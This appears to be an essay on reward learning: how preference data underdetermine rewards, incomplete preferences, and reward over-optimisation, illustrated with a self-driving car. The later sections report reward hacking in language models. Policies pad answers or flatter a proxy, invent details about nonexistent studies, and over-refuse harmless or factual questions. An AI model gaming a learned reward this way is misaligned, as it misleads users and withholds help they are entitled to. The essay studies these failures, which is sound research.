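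People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from someone who improves with practice. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss compared with the best choice shrinks to zero, the observer can infer the best action and nothing more. Suppose a passenger with a choice of four roads always takes the coast road. She may like all four equally, or like the coast road and find the others worthless. Any reward the observer predicts will be far from at least one of these, and watching longer doesn't reduce the error.

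The observer's prospects are better if the passenger's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model of noisy choice and her own estimates approach the truth. The observer can then infer how good each option is, up to a constant, from how often she chooses it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks over time. But the guarantee starts only once she has tried every option and is weak for options she rarely chooses, so it would provide very little assurance about crashes.

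### When the ambiguity costs nothing

Skalse and colleagues themselves offer a good reply to much of this, which is that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. They show that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy.

The reply succeeds completely for level shaping and multiplication by a positive number, which amount to a change of units. If the data consist of unlimited comparisons of lotteries and the stakeholder satisfies the axioms, several rewards still fit the data, but the differences between them have no practical importance, at least for the steps that the car can reach.

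The reply also covers the reversed reward, with −1 for arriving and 49 for crashing, as long as the car stays on the road with a 10% risk. Every action then keeps its expected value, so even mediocre policies stay in the right order. The reply fails on a road with a different risk. Likewise, arbitrary rewards for unreachable steps are harmless only until the car can reach them, and adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless only where all trajectories have the same length.

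When the data are demonstrations by an optimal expert, the rewards that fit them agree on the best policy but may rank the other policies differently. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so the ranking of the others can matter.

The reply does not work for error-free comparisons of definite trips, which Skalse and colleagues name as the exception to their favourable result. Assigning a crash a reward of −50 rather than −9,990 changes the decision about the 90/10 trip, even on the road where the developer collected the data.

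Checking that all the rewards that seem to fit the data recommend the same behaviour does not help when the learner has the wrong model of how people choose, because the stakeholder's own reward may not be among them. If she picks the parked car because the successful trip was reckless, a learner that assumes partial return finds only rewards that rank staying parked above arriving, and their agreement would make the developer more confident in the mistake.

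The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe is harmless if the car only has to copy what the stakeholder already does. The same is true of the ambiguity about why the passenger always takes the coast road. But the developer needs to know more if the car has to avoid the stakeholder's mistakes, or choose another route when the coast road closes.

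## The view that incomplete preferences have no single faithful reward

The difficulties with preference data discussed so far concern how to find the stakeholder's reward among the many that fit her answers, which assumes she has one. On another view, some answers are missing because she has no preference to report. If so, a reward function that gives every outcome a single number contains judgements she never made, and more data can't correct them because there is no right answer to find.

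Doubts about completeness are as old as the theory that assumes it. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern conceding that it may be more realistic to let a person be unable either to rank two options or to call them equally desirable. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann went further, calling completeness inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality (cited in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl, 2015).

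### A small improvement that settles nothing

Suppose the stakeholder judges routes by how quickly she arrives (speed) and how little the car disturbs cyclists and residents (calm). Route a scores 4 on speed and 1 on calm, written (4, 1), and route b scores (1, 4). She has no preference between them. Then the town retimes a traffic light, which turns route a into a+ = (4.5, 1). She prefers a+ to a, since it is faster and otherwise the same, but she still has no preference between a+ and b.

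No reward that gives each route a single number fits these judgements. If a and b get different numbers, the reward ranks one above the other, but she prefers neither. If the reward treats their incomparability as a tie and gives them the same number, it must still rank a+ above a, and therefore above b, which is another preference she doesn't hold.

One way to keep a single number for each option is to ignore small differences between the numbers. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person with limited discernment, who ranks two options only if their values differ by more than some margin. With a margin of 1, the values 0 for a, 0.75 for b and 1.5 for a+ reproduce all three of her judgements.

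This fails as soon as route b can improve too. Let b+ be (1, 4.5), which she prefers to b but can't rank against a or a+. The value of a+ must exceed that of a by more than 1, and likewise for b+ and b, so the combined value of a+ and b+ must exceed that of a and b by more than 2. But a+ can exceed b by at most 1, and b+ can exceed a by at most 1, so the combined difference can be at most 2. No four values meet both requirements, whatever the margin. Benavoli and colleagues therefore distinguish limited discernment from true incomparability, which they attribute to a person having several utilities at once.

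The same pattern can occur with the parked car. A stakeholder might accept any trip with a crash risk of up to one in 1,000, refuse any trip with a risk above one in 100, and have no settled preference in between. She can't rank a trip with a risk of one in 200 against staying parked. She prefers a trip with a risk of one in 250, but she can't rank that against staying parked either. A reward function has a single break-even point, so it must rank at least one of these two trips above or below the parked car.

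### Many utilities in place of one

Dropping completeness from the axioms of expected utility still leaves a good deal of structure. Aumann proposed replacing the single utility function with a set of them, and later economists, including Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004, extended and clarified his approach. If a person's preferences satisfy the remaining axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

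A is at least as good as B exactly when E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U,

where E[u(A)] is the expected utility of lottery A according to u. She prefers A to B if no utility in the set puts A lower and at least one puts it higher. She is indifferent if every utility gives the two lotteries the same value, and she finds them incomparable if some utilities favour A and others favour B. If U contains only one function, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

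For the stakeholder with the unsettled range of risks, U contains every utility that corresponds to a crash return between −9,990 and −990, when arriving has a return of 10 and staying parked has a return of 0. The 90/10 trip ranks below staying parked under all of them. A trip with a one-in-200 risk of a crash has an expected return of 5 if the crash return is −990 and −40 if it is −9,990, so it remains unranked against staying parked.

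The two routes work the same way. Suppose each utility is a weighted average of speed and calm, with a weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Route | Value with a weight of 0.4 on speed | Value with a weight of 0.6 on speed |
|---|---|---|
| a = (4, 1) | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| a+ = (4.5, 1) | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| b = (1, 4) | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Route a+ scores higher than a at every weight, but whether either one beats b depends on the weight. Route a would need a speed score of 5.5 to tie with b even at the lowest weight. If the weights ranged only from 0.48 to 0.52, a+ would already beat b at every weight. The size of the improvement a needs to beat b at every weight therefore measures how incomplete her preferences are.

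In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) proved a related theorem that also covers people with imprecise beliefs about probabilities. If all of a person's preferences follow from a finite list of comparisons, the set of functions that represents them is a region with flat walls, containing every function that agrees with the list. This is the same construction as the feasible set in reward learning. Nau motivates the theorem with the cases of an observer who knows only some of a person's preferences, a person with limited powers of discrimination, and a group whose members disagree.

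A developer can confuse sparse data with incomplete preferences, because the same mathematics represents both as a set of rewards. If the data are merely sparse, one reward in the set is the stakeholder's own, and further answers narrow the set towards it. But if her preferences are incomplete, the whole set represents them, and no honest answer will reduce it to a single reward. If she says she can't rank the trip with a one-in-200 risk against staying parked, the developer learns that her set includes crash returns above and below −1,990, the value at which that trip breaks even. The developer should then search separately for the highest risk she definitely accepts and the lowest risk she definitely refuses, which takes at most about twice as many questions as finding a single limit.

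A set of utilities cannot represent intransitive preferences, because if every utility in it ranks A above B and B above C, every one also ranks A above C. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data on choice under uncertainty in which incomplete and intransitive preferences appear together. It adds that a model allowing both is possible in principle, but that nobody has yet put one into the standard form of theories of risk or tested it on data. For people with both traits, a set of rewards can leave options unranked, which a single reward cannot, but it is still unfaithful because it makes their preferences transitive.

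### Aligning an agent with a set

To be completely aligned with a stakeholder who has gaps in her preferences, the rewards in a set must all agree with her wherever she has a preference and disagree with one another wherever she has none. The set would fail this standard if it also included a reward with a crash return of −50, because it would then leave the 90/10 trip unranked, although she firmly rejects it. It would also fail if it included only crash returns from −2,000 to −1,500, because it would then rank a trip with a one in 500 risk above staying parked, although she does not.

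The narrowest case is a single reward picked from her set, such as one that scores a crash at −2,000. This reward never contradicts a preference she holds, unlike one that scores a crash at −50. In Nau's terms it is an *extension* of her preferences, because it keeps them all and adds more. A developer could truthfully call it compatible with her preferences, but not identical to them.

An agent with a set of rewards also needs a rule for choosing, and Benavoli and colleagues describe two. The first keeps every option that no other option beats on all the utilities. The second keeps only options that are best on at least one utility. Suppose the two utilities are speed and calm, and a third route, c, scores 2.4 on each. The first rule keeps c because no route beats it on both. The second discards it because a is best on speed and b on calm. A stakeholder who likes compromises may want to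 keep c, though with equal weights it scores 2.4, against 2.5 for a and b.

Either rule can leave more than one option. Benavoli and colleagues point to research that explains a variety of human behaviour as a two-stage choice, in which people first discard the clearly worse options and then apply a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. A car could likewise draw lots, stay on its current route, follow a tie-breaking rule published by the developer, or ask the passenger. *Ever since Ellsberg* cites a result by Karni and Vierø that, for investment choices, more incomplete preferences leave a larger set of positions after the first stage. So the more incomplete the stakeholder's preferences are, the more the car's behaviour depends on the second stage, and the more closely a developer should examine it.

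### What people do when they can decline to choose

Cettolin and Riedl effectively ran a small-improvement test with urns. Each participant made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and drawing a ball of the winning colour paid €15. Nobody in the laboratory knew the mixture in urn B, which stayed the same throughout. The number of red balls in urn A went from 100 to zero in steps of five. Participants could also choose a third option, labelled as indifference, which left the decision to a fair chance device. Someone with a single estimate of her chances with urn B should use that option at most once, since urn A gets better or worse by five balls from one choice to the next.

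After excluding people who made plainly inferior choices in the first or last row, the researchers had data from 35 participants. Of these, 23% never used the third option, 29% used it once and 48% used it at least twice, mostly in consecutive rows. Mistakes are unlikely to explain this, because when another group chose between urn A and a certain €7.50, 90% used the option at most once. Raising the prize for urn B to €20 shifted use of the option towards rows in which urn A offered a better chance of winning, as expected if preferences are incomplete. The average number of uses also rose from 2.1 to 2.6, but that difference could be due to chance.

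Some people may enjoy leaving a decision to chance, so the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to separate this motive from incompleteness. Among the participants whose choices did not fit the standard models, about half behaved as incompleteness predicts, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. The standard models had failed for about half of all participants, so roughly a quarter of the total were clear cases of incompleteness.

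Those gaps probably came from not knowing the odds, because hardly anyone showed the pattern when the alternative was a fixed sum. A developer could close such gaps by stating the risk of a crash in the question. Gaps in a person's tastes would remain even if she knew the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti looked for both kinds.

In one experiment, 639 people recruited online compared gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Each participant compared each of two reference gambles with 25 others. In one round, participants could choose from four answers: the first gamble ranks higher, the second ranks higher, the two rank exactly the same, or "I don't know". In another round, they answered the same 50 questions with only the first two options.

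To reward honesty in the round with four answers, the researchers estimated each participant's preferences from her answers, leaving out every "I don't know". They then paid her according to what the estimate implied for gambles she had not been asked to compare. Participants therefore had a reason to give any view they had, and could answer "I don't know" when they had none to keep a guess from distorting the estimate.

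Of the participants, 39% answered "I don't know" at least once, but on average they did so for only 3.3 of the 50 questions. That answer made up 2% to 3% of all comparisons, and "exactly the same" made up about 4.5%. Unclear odds were not the main cause. Among participants who were certain of their estimate of the odds, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The overall share stayed the same when the researchers stated the odds, but rose to 76% when they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous.

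Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for incompleteness that people don't report. Between the two rounds, 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference. If these reversals count as hidden incompleteness, only 2% of participants showed no sign of incompleteness. But occasional mistakes could produce the 95% figure, because someone who reverses herself by accident on 6% of questions has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 50. Stronger evidence is that the reversals were concentrated in the questions that other participants had answered with "I don't know".

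The two experiments make a good case that incomplete preferences exist, but not that they are common. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably capture people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions about money. They expect more gaps in complicated decisions, and the 76% figure supports this. Weighing a passenger's time against a cyclist's fright and comparing two long answers from a language model both seem closer to the complicated case, though neither experiment tested decisions like these.

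### Telling a gap from a tie, a slip or a missing question

A developer who wants to know why the data contain no clear preference between two options can combine several checks.

| What lies behind the unclear data | Answer when "equal" and "don't know" are allowed | Answer after a small improvement to one option | Answers when she must pick one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Equal" | She prefers the improved option | Either, and they may change |
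| Incomparability | "Don't know" | Still "don't know" | Either, and they may change |
| Noise | Usually the option she prefers | She picks the improved option somewhat more often | Mostly the option she prefers |
| A question nobody asked | A preference, once someone asks | Follows from her preference | The same each time, apart from slips |

The small improvement is a fair test only if she notices it when comparing the improved option with the original. Improving each option in turn, as with a+ and b+, also rules out the possibility that she simply cannot detect a small difference in value between the two options. These checks take several questions per pair, so it makes sense to reserve them for contested comparisons that would change what the car does.

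People can also say "don't know" to avoid the effort of thinking, so some researchers attach money to the answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to count two options as incomparable if a person will pay a small amount to postpone the choice. Cettolin and Riedl reply that this assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility.

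The experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) instead lets people choose several items from a menu, under rules that penalize vague or unstable answers. Someone who chooses every item may receive any of them at random, which is safe only if she is indifferent between them. Someone who chooses only some of the items chooses again later, and loses money if her later choice is not among her original ones.

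Even the exchange rate between two values can depend on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* recounts a 1988 finding by Tversky and colleagues that people gave the more prominent of two criteria more weight when they chose between options than when they adjusted one option to match the other. If speed is the more prominent value for the stakeholder, she might say that route *a* needs a speed of 5 to match route *b*, and then choose a route scoring (4.8, 1) over *b*. A developer who used only one of the two methods would get a precise exchange rate and miss the conflict between her answers.

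### How forced choices come to look irrational

Benavoli and colleagues work out what a learner sees when a person must choose between options that she can't compare. In their model she has two utilities and, when forced, combines them in a weighted average. She has a usual weight in mind, but the weight she applies varies from one occasion to the next. The probability that she picks x over y is then approximately

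P(x over y) ≈ Φ( D / (τ · |D₁ − D₂|) ).

D₁ and D₂ are x's leads over y on the two utilities, D is the weighted average of these leads at her usual weight, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose her usual weight on speed is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. On average, a and b are each worth 2.5 to her and a+ is worth 2.75, so a+ leads both by 0.25. a+ differs from a only by an extra 0.5 on speed, and under the formula, she picks a+ over a practically every time. Choosing a+ over b gains her 3.5 on speed but loses her 3 on calm, so a slight change in the weight can reverse her choice, and she picks a+ only 65% of the time.

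The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce these answers. Since she almost always picks a+ over a, a+ must have a much higher value than a. Since she picks a+ over b only 65% of the time, b must be close in value to a+, and therefore also far above a. But she picks a and b equally often. A learner that uses the model will treat the mismatch as carelessness, although she is consistent whenever one option is better in both respects. According to Benavoli and colleagues, an assistant that is sure of her utility then has a reason to overrule her instead of deferring to her.

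In existing data, erratic answers about trade-offs may therefore be a sign of incomparability. Similarly, Nielsen and Rigotti found that participants tended to answer "I don't know" about gambles that were relatively far apart. The sign isn't conclusive, though, because very different options may just be harder to compare, even for someone who has a preference.

If people can decline to choose, a program can learn several utilities instead of one. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utilities who saw sets of options and kept all those she couldn't rule out. Offered options worth (7.25, 1.79) and (9.47, 3.05), she kept only the second, which was better on both utilities. Offered that option and a third worth (9.1, 8.88), she kept both, because each was better on one utility. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the program recovered the shape of both utilities, with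 a range of uncertainty for each.

It recovered the utilities only up to changes that preserve each one's ranking of the options. The result shows which options the person would keep, but not how much better one is than another. For the car, the return of a crash would be as undetermined as before, unless the options included gambles. The example also assumed that the person never makes mistakes and has exactly two utilities. Benavoli and colleagues describe a version that allows for noise, and acknowledge that several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

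They consider the current way of aligning language models flawed from the start because it forces annotators to choose. Whether the flaw has done much damage is an empirical question. If annotators would answer "I don't know" as rarely as the participants did with simple gambles, about one answer in forty would be affected. Adding a third and fourth button to the annotators' screen would be an easy way to find out.

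### Whether preferences are the right target at all

Representing preferences with a set of utilities still makes matching the stakeholder's preferences the goal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that goal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticize four assumptions: that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agents must maximize expected utility, that aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying her preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

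Incomparability is part of their case against the first assumption. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values may share no common scale. They list vector-valued and interval-valued utilities as ways to represent the resulting gaps. The four routes a, a+, b and b+ also rule out intervals, although two scores per route can represent the preferences among them. Suppose each route has an interval of values, and one route ranks above another exactly when its whole interval lies higher. The interval for a+ would have to lie above that for a, which would have to reach at least as high as the bottom of b+. The interval for b+ would have to lie above that for b, which would have to reach at least as high as the bottom of a+. Together, these requirements would put the bottom of a+ above itself.

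Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference omits the reasons behind it. When the stakeholder picks the calm route, the comparison doesn't show whether she thinks frightening cyclists is wrong or merely dislikes the sound of their bells. The difference matters on a road where she can't hear the cyclists. They think reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale, but that AI systems in general should follow standards that fit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

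For a car, such a standard might resemble what the public expects of a competent driver. It has an advantage over one passenger's preferences because it gives the cyclist a say. But an agreed standard such as "drive with due care" has gaps too, and somebody must still decide whether a risk of one in 200 satisfies it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and not meant to be decisive. Their arguments are good reasons to doubt that only a passenger's preferences matter, but a standard that leaves some options unranked still has to be represented.

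### Trading down to a worse option

The classic argument for completeness is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose the stakeholder has booked the trip with a crash risk of one in 250. A trader offers to replace it with staying parked. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. The trader then offers to replace staying parked with the trip that has a risk of one in 200, and again she may accept. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with a trip she considers worse than the one she booked. If she would still have no preference in either comparison after a one-cent fee, the trader can charge her for every swap and keep moving her between a trip and the parked car.

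Her lack of a preference allows these swaps but doesn't require them, whereas someone with circular preferences wants each swap. That makes the trap avoidable, but an engineer would want a guarantee that the car avoids it. The car is guaranteed to do so if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the trip with a risk of one in 250, it refuses the one with a risk of one in 200. If the car is given the offers in advance, it can also compare whole plans and discard any that end with the riskier trip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite recent work by Thornley, Bales and Petersen to support the view that rational agents need not maximize expected utility.

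The rule requires the car's state to include a record of earlier offers, because whether it may take a trip depends on them. A defender of completeness can add that a car following the rule acts as if it had a complete ordering. Once it has given up the safer trip to stay parked and refused the riskier trip, its behaviour fits an ordering with staying parked at the top.

That is true of a single series of trades, but the next day the car might keep the safer trip when the trader offers to replace it, and its behaviour would then fit an ordering with that trip at the top. The rule requires consistency within each series but doesn't favour either ordering. A money pump may therefore give the stakeholder a reason to make up her mind, or the car a reason to behave as if she had, but it provides no evidence about which option she prefers.

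### The car must do something

A more practical objection is that the car will either set out or stay parked, even if the stakeholder's preferences have gaps. Some rule has to decide which, and using a single reward from her set is a convenient one. That reward never contradicts her preferences, always produces an answer, and suits standard training methods, nearly all of which are built for one reward.

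Someone who has to choose between two options need not judge one to be better. A person who can't decide between two jobs and tosses a coin hasn't discovered that she prefers the job the coin picked. This distinction matters because a reward function does more than break ties. It also assigns a size to every preference it adds.

If the reward for a crash is −2,000, a trip with a one in 400 risk of crashing is worth about 5 points, half as much as a safe arrival, even though the stakeholder has no preference between this trip and staying parked. A car maximizing this reward will therefore accept up to 5 points' worth of tolls, noise or inconvenience to others to make the trip. If the reward for a crash is −9,990, which is also within her set, the same trip is worth about −15, and the car would accept similar burdens to avoid it. Tossing a coin to choose between the trip and staying parked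 wouldn't commit anyone to accepting such burdens for the result.

The developer may still have good reasons to use a single reward, and may choose −9,990 because it is the most cautious value the stakeholder could endorse. The caution is then the developer's policy, so if the car later refuses a trip with a one-in-400 risk and the stakeholder asks why, it would be wrong to tell her that she prefers to stay at home.

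## What optimisation does where the preference data are silent

After choosing a single reward, a developer trains the car to maximise it, and training can lead the car to trips that nobody compared. Claiming alignment only on the tested comparisons leaves open how the reward ranks those trips. For a few well-chosen comparisons to be enough, the reward must also match people's preferences about the trips that weren't compared.

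### How a learned reward fills the gaps

When a neural network scores a trip unlike anything in its data, it relies on features that separated preferred trips from rejected ones. If the stakeholder usually picked the faster of two trips, and the fast trips in the data were also safe, the network may learn to reward speed. It will then score a quick trip along the hard shoulder, the emergency lane of a motorway, highly, even though she never compared a fast but unsafe trip with any other.

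Reward models for language models learn similar cues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives length as an example. If longer answers tended to be preferred, the reward model may learn to reward length, and a language model trained on its scores pads its answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology.

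Some of the filled-in values are too high and others too low, but these errors don't cancel out in training, because the car picks the route with the highest learned value. Suppose 1,000 routes are each worth exactly 10 points to the stakeholder, and their learned values scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is about zero, but the route the car picks will have a learned value of about 13.2. The stakeholder still gets 10, so overrating a route harms her only if the route is also a bad one.

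### A reward that is right about 99 trips in 100

Suppose that before training, the car follows a reference policy that takes the motorway on 49.5% of trips, a slower back road on another 49.5% and the hard shoulder on 1%. The stakeholder values the motorway at 10 and the back road at 6. She values a crash at −9,990, and three in a thousand trips along the hard shoulder end in one, so a hard-shoulder trip is worth −20 to her on average. The learned reward is correct for the motorway and the back road but gives the hard shoulder 12 because it is the quickest route.

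This reward is correct on 99% of sampled trips, and its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on random pairs of those trips is about 0.92. But a car that maximizes it takes the hard shoulder every time, because that earns 12 rather than 10. The stakeholder then gets −20 per trip, compared with an average of 7.7 under the reference policy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the worst of three outputs starts with a probability of 2% and has the highest learned reward. It assumes that training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as is usual for language models. The best policy then gives each trip a probability proportional to

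π₀(trip) · exp(r(trip) / λ),

where π₀ is the trip's probability under the reference policy, r is its learned return and λ is the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of how many times likelier its trips have become. Its unit is the nat. For the car, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty λ | Trips on the hard shoulder | Learned return | Return to the stakeholder | KL divergence (nats) |
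|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 13% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 11.0 | −5.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 12.0 | −19.5 | 4.5 |

A little optimisation helps, because the learned reward correctly favours the motorway over the back road. With more optimisation, the learned return keeps rising while the stakeholder's return collapses. *Best-of-n sampling*, which draws n options from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest learned reward, has the same problem. With 256 draws, it picks the hard shoulder 92% of the time.

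A rarer mistake is harder to notice but can still do damage. If only one trip in 10,000 used the hard shoulder, a set of 700 random comparisons would have a 13% chance of including any such trip, so a test of that size would most likely find no error. At the weakest penalty in the table, optimisation would still make the car take the hard shoulder on 37% of its trips.

### When a small error keeps regret small

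A policy's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best available policy, judged by the stakeholder's true preferences. When the car maximizes the learned reward, its regret can't exceed the sum of the reward's errors on the chosen policy and on the best one. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best one under the learned reward, so the two errors must account for any true shortfall. In the example, the errors are 32 and 0, and the regret is 30.

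On the sampled trips, the average error is 0.01 × 32 = 0.32. It grows a hundredfold because the trained car makes the overrated trip 100 times as often. In general, if no trip is more than C times as frequent under a policy as in the data, the average error grows by at most a factor of C.

A low error therefore guarantees low regret if the data cover every trip the car could choose. If each possible trip makes up at least 1% of the data, an average error below 0.005 keeps the error on any single trip below 0.5 and the regret below 1. If the rarest trip makes up a millionth of the data, the average error must be below 0.0000005, and no realistic test set could confirm that. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* is an essay on how close two rewards must be before it is safe to maximize one in place of the other. It lists a paper by Fluri and colleagues whose subtitle states the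 general conclusion, *Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

A penalty for diverging from the reference policy reduces the danger, but how much depends on the size of the mistake. If the learned reward gave the hard shoulder 40 points instead of 12, the car would take it on 99.7% of trips even with λ at 3. A hard limit on the divergence is more dependable. A limit of 0.19 nats would keep use of the hard shoulder to about 12% of trips, however many points the reward gave it.

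### Measuring the distance to a known reward

A developer who knew the true reward could measure how far the learned one is from it. Comparing their values directly doesn't work. Rescaling a reward changes its values but not how it ranks policies, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs have similar values but rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that avoids both problems. Each removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping, scales both rewards to a standard size, and then measures the gap between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

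Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward R₁. If the learned reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the loss from moving from π₁ to π₂, d is the distance, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. The bound covers every such pair of policies, so it holds even if training stops early. A second theorem shows that some pair of policies always has a loss of at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for the worst-case loss to be small relative to the range of possible returns.

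In the car example, the choice can be treated as a single step with three possible results. If one reward puts a crash at −50 and the true one puts it at −9,990, one version of the distance between them is 0.16, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The worst mistake possible under the first reward is to trade the parked car for a trip with a one-in-six chance of a crash. By the true reward, that loses 17% of the range between arriving and crashing, which equals the value of 166 safe arrivals because the crash makes the range so wide. A developer should therefore convert the bound back into points before calling it small.

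Skalse and colleagues also tested 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. One STARC distance had a correlation of 0.87 with regret, compared with about 0.78 for two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked four alternative rewards correctly by closeness to the true one, but were about 0.9 for a reward equivalent to the true one, whose actual distance is 0.

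A STARC distance compares a learned reward with the true reward. This makes it useful in proofs about learning methods and in simulations where researchers choose the true reward, but it can't be used to certify the reward in a particular stakeholder's car, where the true reward is unknown.

### Over-optimization in language models

Researchers can study the problem without a true reward by using a large reward model in place of the person. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used such a "gold" model to label comparisons, trained other reward models, or *proxies*, on the labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, much as in the table for the car. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy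 score but did not measurably raise the gold score.

Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve with these methods, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that this decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

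The latest measurements are less alarming on average, but not in every respect. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxy reward models from the same two families, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. They chose one Qwen and one Llama proxy with equal accuracy (79.8% on held-out comparisons) and ran each combination of policy and proxy three times.

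By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off and never fell more than a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak. On average, the outcome therefore resembles the case of the 1,000 equally good routes, where the learned value is inflated but the stakeholder loses little.

The prompts used in training rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so Wang and colleagues also asked the models about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen policy invented details in 83% of its answers and the Llama policy in 95%. After training against the Qwen proxy, the figures rose to 97% and 100%. After training against the Llama proxy instead, they fell to 17% and 30%, but these policies also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions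 unanswered, typically by explaining how to look up the answer.

Two rewards with the same accuracy on the same kind of comparisons thus led to opposite faults, and neither the accuracy nor the average gold score shows which fault to expect. The policies had only one to two billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently. The gold score is also a learned substitute for human judgement, although independent judge models agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

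*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a similar fault in a reward model for harmlessness. When harmlessness had a high weight in training, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another reward model not used in training gave them low scores. The problem disappeared on a dataset of harmful questions, because refusing was the right answer.

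### Staying near the data

The most common remedy is to limit how far the policy moves from the behaviour in the data. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give theoretical support for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that for any amount of information about what the designer wants, however small, there is a reward containing no more than that amount which improves on an uninformed policy if optimisation is weak enough. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that reward or the right strength of optimisation.

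In the same model, however, a reward that is safe to maximise must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences, where p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, and D measures how far a safe result exceeds what an agent maximising a random reward would achieve. If D is 2.3 bits and p is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits, and a choice between two options supplies at most one. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share a value and argue that the required number of bits would remain huge, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. A reward built from a few known features, like those of Shi and Knox, avoids the bound to the extent that its assumptions are true.

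Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. For M comparisons and a limit of K nats, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers and p is now the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 700 comparisons and p at 1%, the data term is 2.7, so moving further than 2.7 nats can't raise the bound. That is roughly as far as picking the best of 40 answers goes. The proof again assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, although learned rewards depend on exactly this kind of inference.

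Experiments with real networks still matched the predicted growth with data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues trained much smaller proxies on them. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so they don't show what happens when training produces answers the original model would almost never give.

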